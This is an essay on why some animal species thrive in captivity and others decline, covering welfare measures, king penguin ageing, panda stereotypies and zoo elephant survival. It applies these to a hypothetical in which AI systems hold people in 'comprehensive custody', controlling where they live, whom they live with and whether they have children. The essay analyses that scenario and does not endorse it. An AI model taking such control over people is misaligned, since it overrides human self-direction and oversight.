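# Why some species thrive in captivity and others decline, and what this suggests about people in the care of advanced AI

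## The question, and what counts as captivity

Animal species differ widely in how they fare in human care, often even when keepers house and feed them similarly. Among carnivores, American mink typically adapt well to captivity, while zoos struggle to keep polar bears from pacing. Parrots vary as much. In *Nature calls*, Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues (2021) write that cockatiels usually breed well and show little evidence of stress, whereas grey parrots in similar living conditions are prone to chew and pluck their own feathers. Pacing and feather-plucking are stereotypic behaviours, which are repetitive and linked to frustration, attempts to cope or impaired brain function. Biologists treat them as possible signs of poor welfare. Welfare means how well an individual's life goes for that individual, in body and mind.

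In a 2010 review, *Species differences in responses to captivity*, the animal welfare researcher Georgia Mason put the number of animals in human keeping at about 26 billion, from more than 10,000 species. She wrote that most do as well as their wild counterparts or better, but some do worse. Differences among the species are more useful than the total headcount for judging how a wild species would respond to captivity, because livestock presumably make up most of the 26 billion, and people have bred them for life on farms over thousands of years.

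If cockatiels and grey parrots fare differently in captivity because of traits each species already had in the wild, those traits might help predict how another species would fare before anyone has kept it. That species could be humans, who may one day live in conditions that AI systems provide and control almost entirely. The record of captive animals is one of the few sources of evidence on how a species copes when something else controls how it lives.

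### Captivity, taming and domestication

An animal is in captivity when others control its space, food, company and breeding. That covers a laboratory mouse, a dolphin in a marine park and a pet parrot. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants*, a set of regulations under the Endangered Species Act, defines captivity more narrowly, as a controlled environment that people manipulate intensively to produce a chosen species, with boundaries that stop animals, eggs or gametes from getting in or out. The pet parrot fits this definition badly because it will probably never breed. The regulations also list the usual features of captivity: artificial housing, waste removal, health care, protection from predators and a supply of food. Wild animals have none of these services, which partly explains why so many captive animals do well. The regulations refer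 to what captivity takes away only in the wording about boundaries.

A 2025 review, *An update on captive cetacean welfare*, defines captivity as confinement to an artificial environment, usually one that people designed for their own benefit or convenience. This definition applies whatever the keeper's motive, so it includes sanctuaries for whales and dolphins. A genuine sanctuary exists for animals that cannot return to the wild, and it puts each resident's well-being ahead of human interests.

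The philosopher Lori Gruen defines captivity for both people and animals in the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011). On her account, a captive is a normally functioning adult who is confined and controlled, and who relies on those in control for basic needs. She leaves out young children and adults with severe cognitive disabilities because they would depend on others anyway. She includes captive-bred wild animals that would die if released, so people raised to be unable to look after themselves would still count as captives, because captivity produced their dependence.

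Captivity is a matter of an animal's circumstances, while taming and domestication are changes in the animal or its lineage. *From Wild Animals to Domestic Pets, an Evolutionary View of Domestication* (Driscoll, Macdonald and O'Brien, 2009) defines taming as a conditioned change in the behaviour of one individual, and domestication as a permanent genetic change in a bred lineage that gives its members an inherited disposition to associate with people. A hand-raised cheetah is tame but belongs to a wild species, and a Spanish fighting bull is domestic but not tame. Tigers and gorillas breed readily in captivity and remain wild animals, so captive breeding alone is not domestication. Asia's working elephants are tame but not domesticated, because people do not control their breeding. Jared Diamond, quoted in *The Australian dingo* (2019), called them "just tamed wild individuals".

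Scientists do not agree on a definition of domestication (Brookshire 2025, National Geographic). In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) counted 38 definitions for 13 newly coined variants of the word, such as "semidomestic". They propose a definition that requires neither human control nor human intention. A population is domestic if it has adapted so far to an environment created by human activity that it can no longer sustain itself anywhere else. By this definition bedbugs are domestic but horses are not, because herds of horses survive without people.

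On this definition, captivity is clearly distinct from domestication. Captive populations need direct and continuous care, rarely sustain themselves, and often depend on new individuals from outside. Domestication takes many generations, but in the largest deliberate attempt to domesticate zebras, the great majority died within a year without breeding. Such failures led to the popular belief that zebras resist domestication, but Lord and colleagues conclude only that zebras are harder than horses to manage in captivity.

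Schulte-Hostedde and Mastromonaco (2015), in *Integrating evolution in the management of captive zoo populations*, use the word differently. For them, genetic adaptation to an artificial environment under human selection simply is domestication, and zoos can bring it about by accident, because the individuals most at ease with their keepers and enclosures tend to leave more young. The mink shows why this matters for any comparison between species. Farmers have bred American mink since the late 1800s and have selected them for size, temperament and fur colour. A farmed mink's tolerance of its cage may therefore owe something to its pedigree as well as to the way of life of wild mink. (The tolerance is also relative. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review from 2025, still lists cages with too little floor for movement and play among the hazards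 of fur farming.)

However one draws the line, the genetic change happens over generations, so it is faster in species whose generations are short. Human generations are long, so people who came under the control of AI systems would stay genetically much the same for a long time, even if some of them grew thoroughly tame. They would be more like captive tigers or grey parrots than cows. Whether the later stages would count as domestication depends partly on the definition. Lord and colleagues reserve the term for nonhuman populations. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, defines it as a mutualism in which one species controls another's fitness in return for resources or services, which allows for domesticators other than humans, such as insects. He doubts, though, that humans are themselves domesticated.

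### Mismatch and behavioural flexibility

Two general explanations for the species differences recur in the research. One is mismatch, a difference between the conditions a species evolved in and those it is kept in. Natural selection fits an animal's body and behaviour to its surroundings over many generations. If the surroundings change faster than that, the animal keeps responding to cues that no longer mean what they used to. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a 2026 paper about people, uses the human taste for sweetness as its example. Eating anything sweet on sight was a good rule when food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit, but people still have the taste now that food is no longer scarce.

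Captivity can differ from the conditions a species is adapted to in ways a keeper would not notice. Schulte-Hostedde and Mastromonaco describe solitary animals that hold large territories in the wild and meet a mate only when the female is fertile. A zoo may house such a pair side by side all year, which can lead to sexual aggression or a failure to mate. A polar species in a temperate zoo no longer lives through months of near-darkness and months of light. Mammals release the hormone melatonin in the dark, and it times their reproduction to the seasons, so a change of latitude may disrupt breeding even if the enclosure otherwise looks adequate. Noise, flooring and the way food is delivered can also differ from those in the species' natural environment.

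Mellor and colleagues point to frustration as the way a mismatch turns into poor welfare. Captivity prevents an animal from doing things it remains strongly motivated to do, even when it no longer needs to do them. A parrot with a full dish has no need to search for food, but it may still be motivated to spend much of the day searching.

The idea of mismatch is too broad by itself to explain why only some species do badly in captivity. *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* (Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues, 2023) calls captivity an "evolutionarily new environment", but it is new for every wild species. If novelty alone did the damage, they would all do badly, and by Mason's account most of them do not. Some of the novelty is good for the animals, such as the absence of predators and the steady supply of food. *Plastic animals in cages* (Mason,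 Burn and colleagues, 2013) describes captivity as tending to be "safer yet more monotonous" than the environments people have altered in the wild, such as cities. A mismatch hypothesis is therefore testable only if it specifies a particular difference, such as in company or foraging, and predicts that the species for which that difference is largest will fare worst.

The other explanation is behavioural flexibility, the ability to change behaviour to suit new conditions. It is one form of what biologists call phenotypic plasticity, in which an individual's behaviour, physiology and even build can change with its circumstances while its genes stay the same. Flexibility works within a lifetime, so a species can use it immediately. Schulte-Hostedde and Mastromonaco suggest that plasticity may matter most for long-lived species with long generations, which cannot evolve quickly, though they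 doubt that it offsets the genetic effects of captivity in the long run. Humans are a clear example of a long-lived species with long generations.

Mason and colleagues treat captivity as a form of rapid environmental change caused by humans, like urbanisation or moving species to new places. Large-brained, inventive animals tend to cope well with those other changes, so there is good reason to expect them to cope with captivity too. The same might be true of animals that can eat many foods and live in many habitats. Upbringing also matters. Captive-reared animals may show smaller stress responses than parents caught in the wild as adults, but a captive upbringing can make animals less flexible and sometimes less able to breed. If something similar held for people, we would need to consider those who entered the care of AI systems as adults separately from those born into it.

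The opposite prediction is just as reasonable. Large brains and broad habits evolved in animals that explore, make decisions and solve problems, and captivity offers few problems to solve. On this view, intelligence makes captivity harder to bear. Mellor and colleagues set out both hypotheses. Under one, small-brained specialists should have the most trouble in captivity, and under the other, intelligent generalists should. Much of the forecast for humans depends on which is right, since humans rank extremely high in both intelligence and breadth of habits.

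Mellor and colleagues also consider whether endangered species do worse in captivity, because rare animals are often timid or wide-ranging and small captive populations become inbred. Humans are not rare, since billions are alive, but a keeper who divided people into small closed groups could still cause inbreeding.

### The question about people

Comprehensive AI custody is a hypothetical state in which AI systems provide for and control nearly all the conditions of people's lives. No one has observed it. The definition requires both provision and control. A pensioner who lives on a state income and free medicine is largely provided for, but she can still move house, marry or refuse a meal. Someone who asks an AI system for advice every day is even further from custody. People would be in custody if the systems that supplied their food also decided where they lived, who they lived with and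 whether they had children, as a keeper does for an animal. It would still be custody if the AI had kind intentions, just as a dolphin sanctuary is still captivity.

The question is which human traits would predict flourishing, and which would predict decline, if AI systems provided and controlled everything. This is a question about welfare, and even a good answer would leave a moral question open. Gruen asks whether anything is wrong with holding captives whose needs are all met and who do not suffer. She grants that a captive kept safe and well fed may be better off for it, and that if liberty is only a means to well-being, some other means might serve as well. But if directing one's own life is part of what makes it good, no amount of care will make up for losing that. The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane, whom she quotes, thinks most animals have no such interest in freedom because they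 cannot form and revise plans for their lives. Gruen replies that animals choose what to do and whom to do it with, and that their liberty to choose is valuable in itself. Neither doubts that people have an interest in running their own lives, so results from zoos could show at most how healthy and settled people in AI custody would be.

Gruen also warns against taking captives at their word. People sometimes scale back their desires to fit their conditions, and may then sincerely report that they are content. A sociologist who replied to Gruen's essay drew on Steven Lukes's work on power to argue that control can shape what people want, so that nobody sees a conflict of interests. The problem would be acute if an AI keeper controlled everything the people in its care saw and learned. Contentment in AI custody would still be evidence, but weaker evidence than the same contentment in people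 who had other lives to compare theirs with.

The first step in answering the question is to choose measures, since an animal that lives long but spends its life pacing does well on lifespan and badly on behaviour. The next is to compare captive animals with a wild or semi-wild reference population. The comparative method, which tests whether a trait predicts an outcome across many species while allowing for their shared ancestry, can then identify the traits that matter. Scoring humans on those traits gives a forecast, which can be checked against people who already live in full care. The last step is to allow for how an AI keeper would differ from a zoo.

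## Deciding what to measure

King penguins in zoos typically outlive wild king penguins by about seven years, but at any given age their blood carries chemical marks typical of an older bird. Whether zoo life seems to suit them therefore depends on whether researchers measure lifespan or biological age. Researchers judge how captive animals fare mainly by survival, breeding and infant deaths, stereotypic behaviour, stress hormones and immune signs, and in a few recent studies by biological ageing. All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe how an animal's life goes for the animal.

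### Survival

Survival takes less judgement to record than any other measure. Zoos keep dates of birth and death, but researchers studying wild animals usually have to infer a death from an animal's absence. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (Cristofari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used electronic monitoring of 1,895 wild birds of known age. It treated a bird as dead after two years without a detection, because only about 0.3% of such birds were ever detected again.

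Lifespan reflects any harm serious enough to kill, including some that keepers may overlook. Standard laboratory cages hold little more than bedding and nesting material. *Waking inactivity as a welfare indicator in laboratory mice* (MacLellan, Nazal and colleagues, 2022) notes that these cages raise rates of illness and death in rodents in a way that fits chronic stress. But lifespan doesn't reflect harms that make a life worse without shortening it. For example, some carnivores live longer in zoos than in the wild and still spend much of the day pacing.

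Survival can also be a misleading measure. A captive animal may outlive its wild relatives only because nothing eats it, and a vet can keep a frail animal alive for years. Since captivity removes so many causes of death, a shorter life there is strong evidence that something is wrong, but a longer life is much weaker evidence that things are going well. The same would hold for people in AI custody, because good medicine could lengthen their lives whether or not they flourished.

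### Breeding and infant deaths

Breeding can fail in an animal that otherwise looks healthy. Prolonged exposure to stress hormones can suppress sex hormones and so affect eggs, sperm and mating behaviour. *Chronic captivity stress in wild animals is highly species-specific* (Fischer and Romero, 2019), a review of wild animals newly brought into captivity, found reduced reproductive capacity in 17 of 23 studies. After three months in captivity, male house sparrows had smaller testes and made less sperm, and their beaks had changed from breeding-season black to winter brown.

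Most managed breeding programmes for established zoo populations also produce too few young to replace the animals that die, according to Martin, Owen and colleagues (2020) in *Stereotypic behaviour predicts reproductive performance and litter sex ratio in giant pandas*. As few as 20% of the pairs that programme managers recommend have young before the next breeding plan.

Animals can fail to breed for reasons other than poor welfare. Zoos often choose pairs for their genes, and the two animals may not like each other. Keepers can also raise breeding figures without improving the animals' lives. Panda centres, for example, use artificial insemination and swap twin cubs so that the mother nurses each in turn. Birth rates would be an even poorer guide to the welfare of people, who often choose to have few children or none.

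Infant deaths can reveal problems that a count of births misses, but they have several causes. Martin and colleagues separated two of these causes in pandas. They treated rearing by the mother as a sign that she had not abandoned the cub. Mothers who abandon a cub usually do so within the first week. Survival to one year reflected her care over the following months and, later, the cub's own behaviour and immune system.

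### Stereotypic behaviour

Stereotypic behaviour differs between groups of animals. Carnivores tend to pace, hoofed animals to lick or bite objects, and primates to repeat body movements on the spot, according to the review *Zoo Animal Welfare Assessment*. Pacing is the most common form of route-tracing, in which an animal repeats the same path.

A captive bear may pace for different reasons, and an observer cannot tell them apart just by timing the pacing. The bear may be frustrated now because it cannot range, forage or find a mate. Pacing may also help it cope with a poor enclosure. Or the cause may be barren conditions early in life, which can have lasting effects on the nervous system, so the bear may go on pacing after its keepers have moved it somewhere much better.

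Attempts to treat stereotypic behaviour show how much its cause matters. The usual treatment is enrichment, such as adding puzzles, shelter or hidden food to an enclosure. In a meta-analysis of zoo studies, Swaisgood and Shepherdson (2005) found that enrichment was associated with a significant reduction in the behaviour about 53% of the time. Some of the failures may have happened because the enrichment was the wrong kind, and others because the behaviour was a lasting effect of past harm that no enrichment could remove. *Effects of temporary access to environmental enrichment*, a 2024 experiment, found that mice with access to a playpen performed more stereotypic behaviour than mice without it. The mice with access may have felt worse, coped more actively, or become keener to leave the home cage once they had experienced something better.

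*Can't stop, won't stop*, a survey by Mason and Latham (2023, first published in 2004), reports that about 68% of the situations that cause or increase stereotypic behaviour also reduce welfare. Among animals in the same poor environment, though, about 60% of accounts linked an individual's stereotypic behaviour with better welfare, and about 20% with worse.

These findings are compatible. A bare enclosure deprives every animal in it, so it tends to produce more pacing and worse welfare than a good one. Animals in the same enclosure are deprived to much the same degree but respond differently. Mason and Latham suggest that a stereotypy may give an animal some of the benefit of the behaviour it replaces, which they call "do-it-yourself enrichment". Repetition may also be soothing in itself, as a mantra is for some people. They add that a stereotypy can become a habit or come from a general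 difficulty in stopping any behaviour once it has begun, and that either makes it a poor guide to the animal's present state.

An animal that does not pace may have stopped responding to its surroundings. Some mice in barren cages lie still with their eyes open during hours when mice are normally active. MacLellan and colleagues found more of this inactivity in standard cages than in well-equipped ones. The mice that lay this way most also spent longer floating instead of swimming when the researchers put them in water. Drug researchers interpret this floating as helplessness, although others dispute the test.

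In *Inactive but awake behaviour as indicating a depression-like state in mice*, Trevarthen, Davy and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of housing more directly by moving some mice between barren and enriched cages after three weeks. Waking inactivity generally rose in mice that lost enrichment and fell in those that gained it. Both teams' results suggest that the stillness is a response to poor housing, though neither team has shown that the mice are depressed in the human sense. If a survey counted only pacing, the motionless mice would appear to be doing well.

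Inheritance affects which response an animal shows. When MacLellan and colleagues housed mice of three strains together, one of each per cage, one strain was especially prone to lie still and another to stereotypic behaviour. This pattern may not be general, since Trevarthen and colleagues found that barren cages affected stillness most in a close relative of the strain that seldom lay still in the earlier study. Species could differ in the same way, so two might be equally distressed even though figures for stereotypic behaviour included only the one that paced.

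### The giant panda breeding study

Stereotypic behaviour can be hard to interpret even within one species, such as the giant panda. Martin and colleagues observed 101 adult pandas, 29 males and 72 females, at two breeding centres in Sichuan, one from 1997 to 2002 and the other from 2012 to 2016. They planned 90-minute sessions about four times a month and recorded any behaviour that a panda repeated at least three times in a fixed way. They counted pacing separately from stereotypies without walking, such as tongue-flicking, paw-sucking and head-tossing. They compared the counts with breeding records from the same year, which covered 213 breeding attempts and 71 litters for the males, and 118 attempts and 57 litters for the females.

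Males that paced more were more likely to father cubs. They also seemed more likely to mate, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. Females that performed more non-walking stereotypies were less likely to mate and to rear their own cubs, and their cubs were less likely to survive to one year. However, females that showed any stereotypic behaviour were more likely to produce a cub than females that showed none.

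The males' pacing is easier to explain. In the wild, male pandas range widely for months in search of females, who are each fertile for only two or three days. The captive males paced more in the breeding season, mostly along the wall they shared with a female. Martin and colleagues conclude that the males with the strongest sexual drive probably paced most and bred best, so their pacing was a sign of vigor as well as real frustration.

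The researchers could not choose between several explanations for the results in females. Some females may have found captivity harder to bear, or still been affected by the smaller, barer enclosures where some of the pandas had once lived. Stereotypic behaviour may have lowered their stress enough to protect their fertility while interfering with mothering. Or the females without stereotypies may have been the ones doing poorly, either overweight or in a depression-like state that made them less fertile.

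Mothers with more stereotypic behaviour also had more daughters, which may be a sign of stress, since stress shifts births towards daughters in many animals. But body fat is thought to favour sons, so the same result would appear if the females with less of this behaviour were fatter. The study is correlational, and the pandas' early histories were mostly unknown. It still shows that one kind of behaviour can accompany breeding success in males and poor mothering in females at the same centres.

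Stereotypic behaviour is therefore more useful for comparing environments or species than for ranking individuals who live together. Even then, Mason and Latham warn against using simple frequencies to compare stereotypies that differ in form or in how long they have been established, or animals that differ in biology or experience. A survey across species should at least compare the same behaviour, such as pacing, in each species, and should not assume that a species that never paces is content.

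### Stress hormones and immune signs

When a vertebrate meets a threat, its adrenal glands release glucocorticoids within minutes. The main one is cortisol in most mammals and fish, and corticosterone in birds and reptiles. These hormones direct the body's resources to immediate survival. A short rise is useful, but a long one can lead to weight loss, weaker immunity and failed reproduction. Because capture raises hormone levels, researchers try to draw blood within about three minutes of it. Droppings are easier to collect and reflect the average level over several hours or days.

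Fischer and Romero asked whether wild animals eventually adjust to captivity. They gathered studies of wild-caught animals that had spent at least three days in captivity, excluding animals known to be captive-bred. Most of the papers did not report how large the effects were, so they counted results instead of combining them. In 25 of 59 results, the captives' hormone levels were still higher than those of free-living animals when the study ended. Levels did not differ in 10 results and were lower in 8.

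Studies that sampled the animals repeatedly are more informative, because they show whether a rise in hormones fades. In 16 of 38 such results, levels rose and then returned to the free-living level, as expected, while 12 showed no such decline. Levels fell below the free-living level in 5 and did not change in 4. Among animals that had spent three months or more in captivity, 5 of 11 results still showed raised hormones. Roughly half of species therefore seem to adjust, at least by this measure.

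Species differed greatly in how their stress hormones changed after capture. Mouse lemurs were back to normal by the fifth day, while Fijian ground frogs took until the twenty-fifth. White rhinos still had raised levels after 75 days. In many black rhinos, levels spiked in the first two weeks and then dropped well below where they had been at capture. But reproductive hormones fell in both rhino species, so the black rhinos' low stress hormones did not mean that they had adjusted. Studies of the same species can also conflict. House sparrows' levels came down within six weeks in one study but stayed high for the full 66 days in another.

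Other signs of stress recovered at different rates. Animals lost weight in 23 of 36 results, and in 9 of those 23 they regained it before the study ended. Lasting stress also tends to raise the ratio of one kind of white blood cell (neutrophils, or heterophils in birds) to another (lymphocytes). The ratio was still high at the end of 10 of 21 studies, but less often in animals that had been captive longer. Fischer and Romero suggest that bodies may become less sensitive to glucocorticoids, so that weight and the blood cell ratio recover while levels of these hormones stay high.

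The counts have weaknesses. House sparrows alone supply 5 of the 25 results in which hormones were still raised, so the totals do not represent species evenly. Researchers who found no difference may have been less likely to publish. The review also covers only animals that once lived free, so it applies mainly to people who entered AI custody as adults.

A hormone reading is also ambiguous. Glucocorticoids help to regulate metabolism, so a change may mean only that an animal needs a different amount of energy. *Behavioral Diversity as a Potential Indicator of Positive Animal Welfare* (Miller, Vicino and colleagues, 2020) points out that cortisol can rise in good situations too. A low reading may come from a calm animal or from one whose adrenal glands are exhausted. In African green monkeys, the hormones were high for only a day, yet the adrenal glands had almost doubled in mass after 45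 days.

The white-cell ratio has a similar limit, because it does not show how well an animal can fight infection. When researchers mixed captive animals' blood with bacteria, blood from several toad species killed fewer bacteria than before captivity, while blood from house sparrows killed more.

Hormone levels don't reliably match behaviour either. Stereotypic behaviour usually occurs without a rise in cortisol, according to *Changes in Stereotypies*. If the behaviour helps animals cope, those that perform it should have lower cortisol than neighbours that don't, but *Plasma cortisol and faecal cortisol metabolites concentrations in stereotypic and non-stereotypic horses* describes the evidence on this as contradictory.

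### Biological ageing

Biological ageing is the newest of these measures. Chemical tags called methyl groups attach to DNA, mainly at CpG sites, where the DNA letter C comes just before a G, and help control which genes are active. At some of these sites, the share of a sample's DNA that carries a tag changes predictably with age. Researchers can use samples from animals of known age to fit a formula, called an epigenetic clock, that estimates age from the tags. If the clock gives 20 years for a bird that hatched 15 years ago, the bird's age acceleration is five years. Researchers first built these clocks for humans and now have them for mice, chimpanzees, bats, whales and other animals, according to *Epigenetic Signatures of Ageing in Asian Elephants*. In many species, the clocks predict frailty and the risk of death.

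Cristofari and colleagues built one for king penguins. In the wild these birds can fast for up to eight weeks and swim as far as 1,200 kilometres in a few days. In a zoo they get regular food and have little room to swim. The team used 64 blood samples from males, including repeat samples from some birds. Thirty-four samples came from a wild colony on Possession Island in the southern Indian Ocean, 10 from Zoo Zürich and 20 from Loro Parque in Tenerife. They chose males because a male fasts for about six weeks or more at the start of breeding while he incubates the egg, so his life changes most in a zoo.

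To build the clock, the researchers first kept the 10,205 sites where methylation tracked age most clearly. They reduced these to a smaller set of shared patterns, then estimated the age of each sample with a formula fitted to the other 63. The zoo birds looked 6.48 years older than wild birds of the same age. The two zoos did not differ from each other, so a problem at just one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

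The size of the gap depends on the method. A clock fitted only to zoo birds gave 6.32 years, and one fitted only to wild birds gave 3.83. A cruder average of the age-related sites, which did not use information about where a bird lived, gave 2.63. Cristofari and colleagues conclude that the true figure probably lies between 2.63 and 6.48 years. The University of Helsinki's *Well-Fed Penguins Live Longer but Age Faster* says that a 15-year-old zoo penguin has the body of a 20-year-old wild one.

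The zoo birds looked older throughout adult life, but the gap was about the same at all the ages sampled, so "age faster" is a loose description. The team sampled mainly birds of breeding age, so they cannot tell whether the difference arises early in life or builds up gradually.

The zoo birds nevertheless lived longer. This part of the study covered both sexes and many more birds, with 1,895 from the wild and 305 from zoos around the world. Median survival was 13.5 years in the wild, compared with 20.7 for males and 20.8 for females in zoos. At a given age, a zoo bird's risk of death was a little under half that of a wild bird. Veterinary care and protection from predators, hunger and storms evidently outweighed any harm from faster ageing.

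The cause of the ageing is uncertain. The zoo birds were not obese, averaging 11.8 kilograms against about 12 in the wild between breeding periods. Ordinary stress is also an unlikely cause, because methylation near the gene for the glucocorticoid receptor suggested that their stress was low. Other methylation differences were near genes involved in growth, nutrient use and the daily body clock. Cristofari and colleagues suspect constant food, little exercise and disrupted rhythms, but they could not separate these from one another or from the monotony of a zoo. The Helsinki statement describes a follow-up in which penguins eat less and exercise more, which should help narrow down the cause.

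The study also included only one wild colony. Every bird sampled was still alive, so nobody knows whether the birds with the most age acceleration die sooner. The clock is also new. When the team tested the method on 64 men, it separated smokers from men who had never smoked, but the team had made the test easier by choosing smokers with high age acceleration and non-smokers with low. The direction of the penguin result is well supported because it was the same in every version of the analysis, but the size of the effect and its consequences for health are less certain.

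### Using the measures together

Nearly all these measures detect trouble, and an animal without signs of trouble may still not be thriving. Miller and colleagues propose behavioural diversity as a positive measure. It combines the number of different things an animal does with how evenly it divides its activity among them. It was higher with enrichment in about 79% of 28 studies. It has not yet been validated, and in cheetahs one study found that it fell as stress hormones rose while another found the opposite. People, unlike animals, can also describe how they are, although Gruen's warning about captives who scale back their desires applies to what they say.

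No single measure settles whether a species does well in captivity, so a fair assessment needs evidence on survival, breeding, behaviour and physical condition. Where the measures disagree, the assessor should report the results side by side rather than average them into one score, because the disagreement may help identify what kind of harm to look for. For king penguins in zoos, the assessor would report longer lives and fewer young than in the wild, signs of low hormonal stress, and bodies that seem several years older than their age. The assessor would also have to list stereotypic behaviour as unknown, since Cristofari and colleagues did not measure it.

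## Comparing captive lives with wild ones: the elephant dispute

Elephants are the best-known test of whether a species lives as long in captivity as in the wild. In 2008, a study in *Science* reported that female elephants in European zoos died much younger than females in a Kenyan national park and in the timber camps of Myanmar. In July 2026, a study in *Scientific Reports* found that zoo elephants now survived about as well as those populations, or better. Zoos changed a good deal in between, but the two teams also counted different elephants and different deaths, which explains much of the difference between their figures.

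### Survival curves, medians and life expectancy

Elephants live so long that any set of records covering a few decades includes many animals that have not died yet. *Nontraditional systems in aging research*, a review, puts the maximum lifespan of wild females at about 74 years for African elephants and 80 for Asian ones. An average age at death leaves out the animals still alive, so it makes lives look shorter than they are. The Korea Times' *Poor living conditions, stress plague elephants in Korean zoos* (2026) describes a survey by the campaign group Animal Liberation Wave, which found an average age at death of 32.1 years among 10 captive elephants that had died of known causes. A healthy 50-year-old in one of the same zoos would not affect that average.

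Researchers get round the problem with a survival curve, which shows the share of animals still alive at each age. The usual method, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier devised, multiplies together the chances of getting past each age at which an animal died:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … , for every age at death up to t

S(t) is the share of elephants that survive beyond age t, d is the number of deaths at a given age, and n is the number of elephants under observation just before that age. An elephant still alive when the records end is censored, which means it counts in n only up to the age it has reached.

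Suppose a zoo database holds ten elephants. Two die at age 1, which leaves 80% alive. Two more are alive at age 5 when the records end, so only six remain under observation. One of the six dies at 12, and the share surviving falls to 80% × 5/6, or about 67%. Two of the remaining five die at 20, and the share falls to 40%. It is now below half for the first time, so the median lifespan is 20 years. The average age at death of the five elephants that died is only 10.8 years.

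Life expectancy at birth is the mean lifespan, which equals the area under the whole survival curve. It can differ greatly from the median when many animals die young and the survivors live long. The median is also unstable in such a population. Few elephants die in early and middle adulthood, so the curve is nearly flat there. If it crosses 50% on that stretch, a few extra deaths can shift the median by a decade or more.

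### The 2008 study

Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2008), in *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants*, used the records of 786 females that had lived in European zoos between 1960 and 2005, of which 302 were African and 484 Asian. They compared the African elephants with 1,089 females in and around Amboseli National Park in Kenya. For the Asian elephants they used 2,905 females belonging to the Myanma Timber Enterprise, a state logging company. Their main figures were these:

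| Females | Deaths counted | Median lifespan (years) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | All | 16.9 | 16.4 to unknown |
| African, Amboseli | All | 35.9 | 33.8 to 40.3 |
| African, Amboseli | All except those that people caused | 56.0 | 51.5 to unknown |
| Asian, born in zoos | All | 18.9 | 17.7 to 34.0 |
| Asian, born in timber camps | All | 41.7 | 38.2 to 44.6 |

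The zoo medians are less precise than they look. The interval for Asian elephants extends to 34 years, and the one for African elephants has no upper limit because too few zoo-born females had died to estimate one. The comparisons by age are more reliable. Clubb and colleagues split the elephants' lives into infancy (the first year), a juvenile period up to age 10, and adulthood, because the difference in risk between zoos and the other populations changed with age.

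African elephant calves and juveniles survived as well in zoos as in Amboseli, but adult females died earlier. Their survival had improved over the years, yet in 2005 an adult female's risk of death in a zoo was still 2.8 times that in Amboseli, excluding deaths caused by people, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.2 to 6.5. In zoos, an Asian elephant's first pregnancy had a 42% chance of producing a calf that lived to one year, compared with 83% in the timber camps. Juveniles born in zoos then survived about as well as those born in the camps, but adults again died earlier, and their survival had not clearly improved since 1960.

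A longer draft of the study, *Compromised survivorship, fecundity and population persistence in zoo elephants*, also covers breeding. Zoo females of both species had far fewer calves than females in the reference populations, even in their prime, and they stopped breeding early in adulthood. This was partly because many had little access to a male. The draft projected that, without imports or better breeding, Europe's zoo elephants would decline by about 10% a year.

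The researchers suggested stress and obesity as causes. Zoo adults were fatter than elephants in the reference populations, and zoo-born Asian calves were heavier and fatter than calves from the camps. Either could reduce fertility and shorten life, but the researchers could not tell from the survival records which was responsible.

### Choosing a reference population

Zoo researchers already had much higher figures. In a *Science News* report on the dispute, Milius cites 2004 work by Willis and Robert Wiese of the San Diego Zoo. They put the lifespan of female elephants at 33 years for African and 44.8 for Asian elephants in North American zoos, and at 47.6 years for Asian elephants in European zoos.

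The European figure is nearly 29 years above Clubb and colleagues' median for zoo-born Asian females on the same continent. Willis gave two reasons, both of which raise the result. He and Wiese had pooled zoo-born and wild-caught elephants, and they had left out deaths in the first year of life. A calf that arrives from the wild at age three has already survived the most dangerous part of its life, so it cannot be recorded as an infant death. Willis nevertheless thought that zoos had probably not yet matched the survival of wild African elephants.

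The choice of which wild deaths to count matters as much. A Scientific American news report gave African elephants in Amboseli a life expectancy of 36 years, while *Truncated Lives*, a short item in the same magazine on the same study, gave 56. Both numbers are in the 2008 paper, but only the lower one counts deaths caused by people. Between 1972 and 2004, people caused the deaths of 142 females in the Amboseli records. Maasai herders speared some, the authorities shot others, and some died from poison or in traffic. The total includes calves that died after people killed their mothers.

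To get the 56-year figure, Clubb and colleagues treated elephants killed by people as censored, as if their records had ended on the day they died. This assumes that those elephants would otherwise have faced the same risks as the rest. The 56-year figure therefore estimates how long elephants would live in Amboseli if nobody killed them, while the 36-year figure describes how long they lived under actual conditions. The first is the better comparison for judging whether a zoo meets all of an elephant's physical needs, and the second is the one to use when deciding whether a particular elephant would live longer in a zoo or in Amboseli.

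Adult female African elephants in Amboseli outlived those in zoos even when the researchers counted killings, so excluding killings changed only the size of the gap. For wild-born Asian adults, the conclusion depended on which deaths the researchers counted. Those in zoos had worse survival than those in timber camps when the researchers excluded killings and the years just after capture, but the two groups survived about equally well when those deaths were included.

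*Truncated Lives* also wrongly lists the timber elephants under the heading "in the wild". *Population genomic assessment of semi-captive Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) from Myanmar* (2026) describes their routine. They haul and stack logs for about eight hours a day from age 18 until they retire at 55. Vets check them regularly, and the company sometimes moves them between camps. After work they roam the surrounding forest until morning, finding their own food and mating without supervision, sometimes with wild bulls.

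The Asian half of the 2008 study therefore compared two kinds of life under human control. In the camps, people controlled the elephants' work but left them to feed, wander and choose mates at night. In European zoos, people controlled almost everything, and the elephants died younger. This is suggestive for the question about people in AI custody, which also depends on how much the keeper controls. But the camps and zoos also differ in climate, diet and exercise, and nobody has separated the effects of these from the effect of freedom to roam.

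The researchers deliberately chose Amboseli as a demanding standard. They wanted populations with enough food and water and no hunting, which zoos "should reasonably expect to at least match". *The reproductive advantages of a long life*, a study of the same elephants, reports minimal poaching across a range of about 8,000 square kilometres, although the park covers only 392. Clubb and colleagues argued that Amboseli was, if anything, a cautious choice, because its elephant population was growing by 3.75% a year, compared with more than 8% in several South African reserves.

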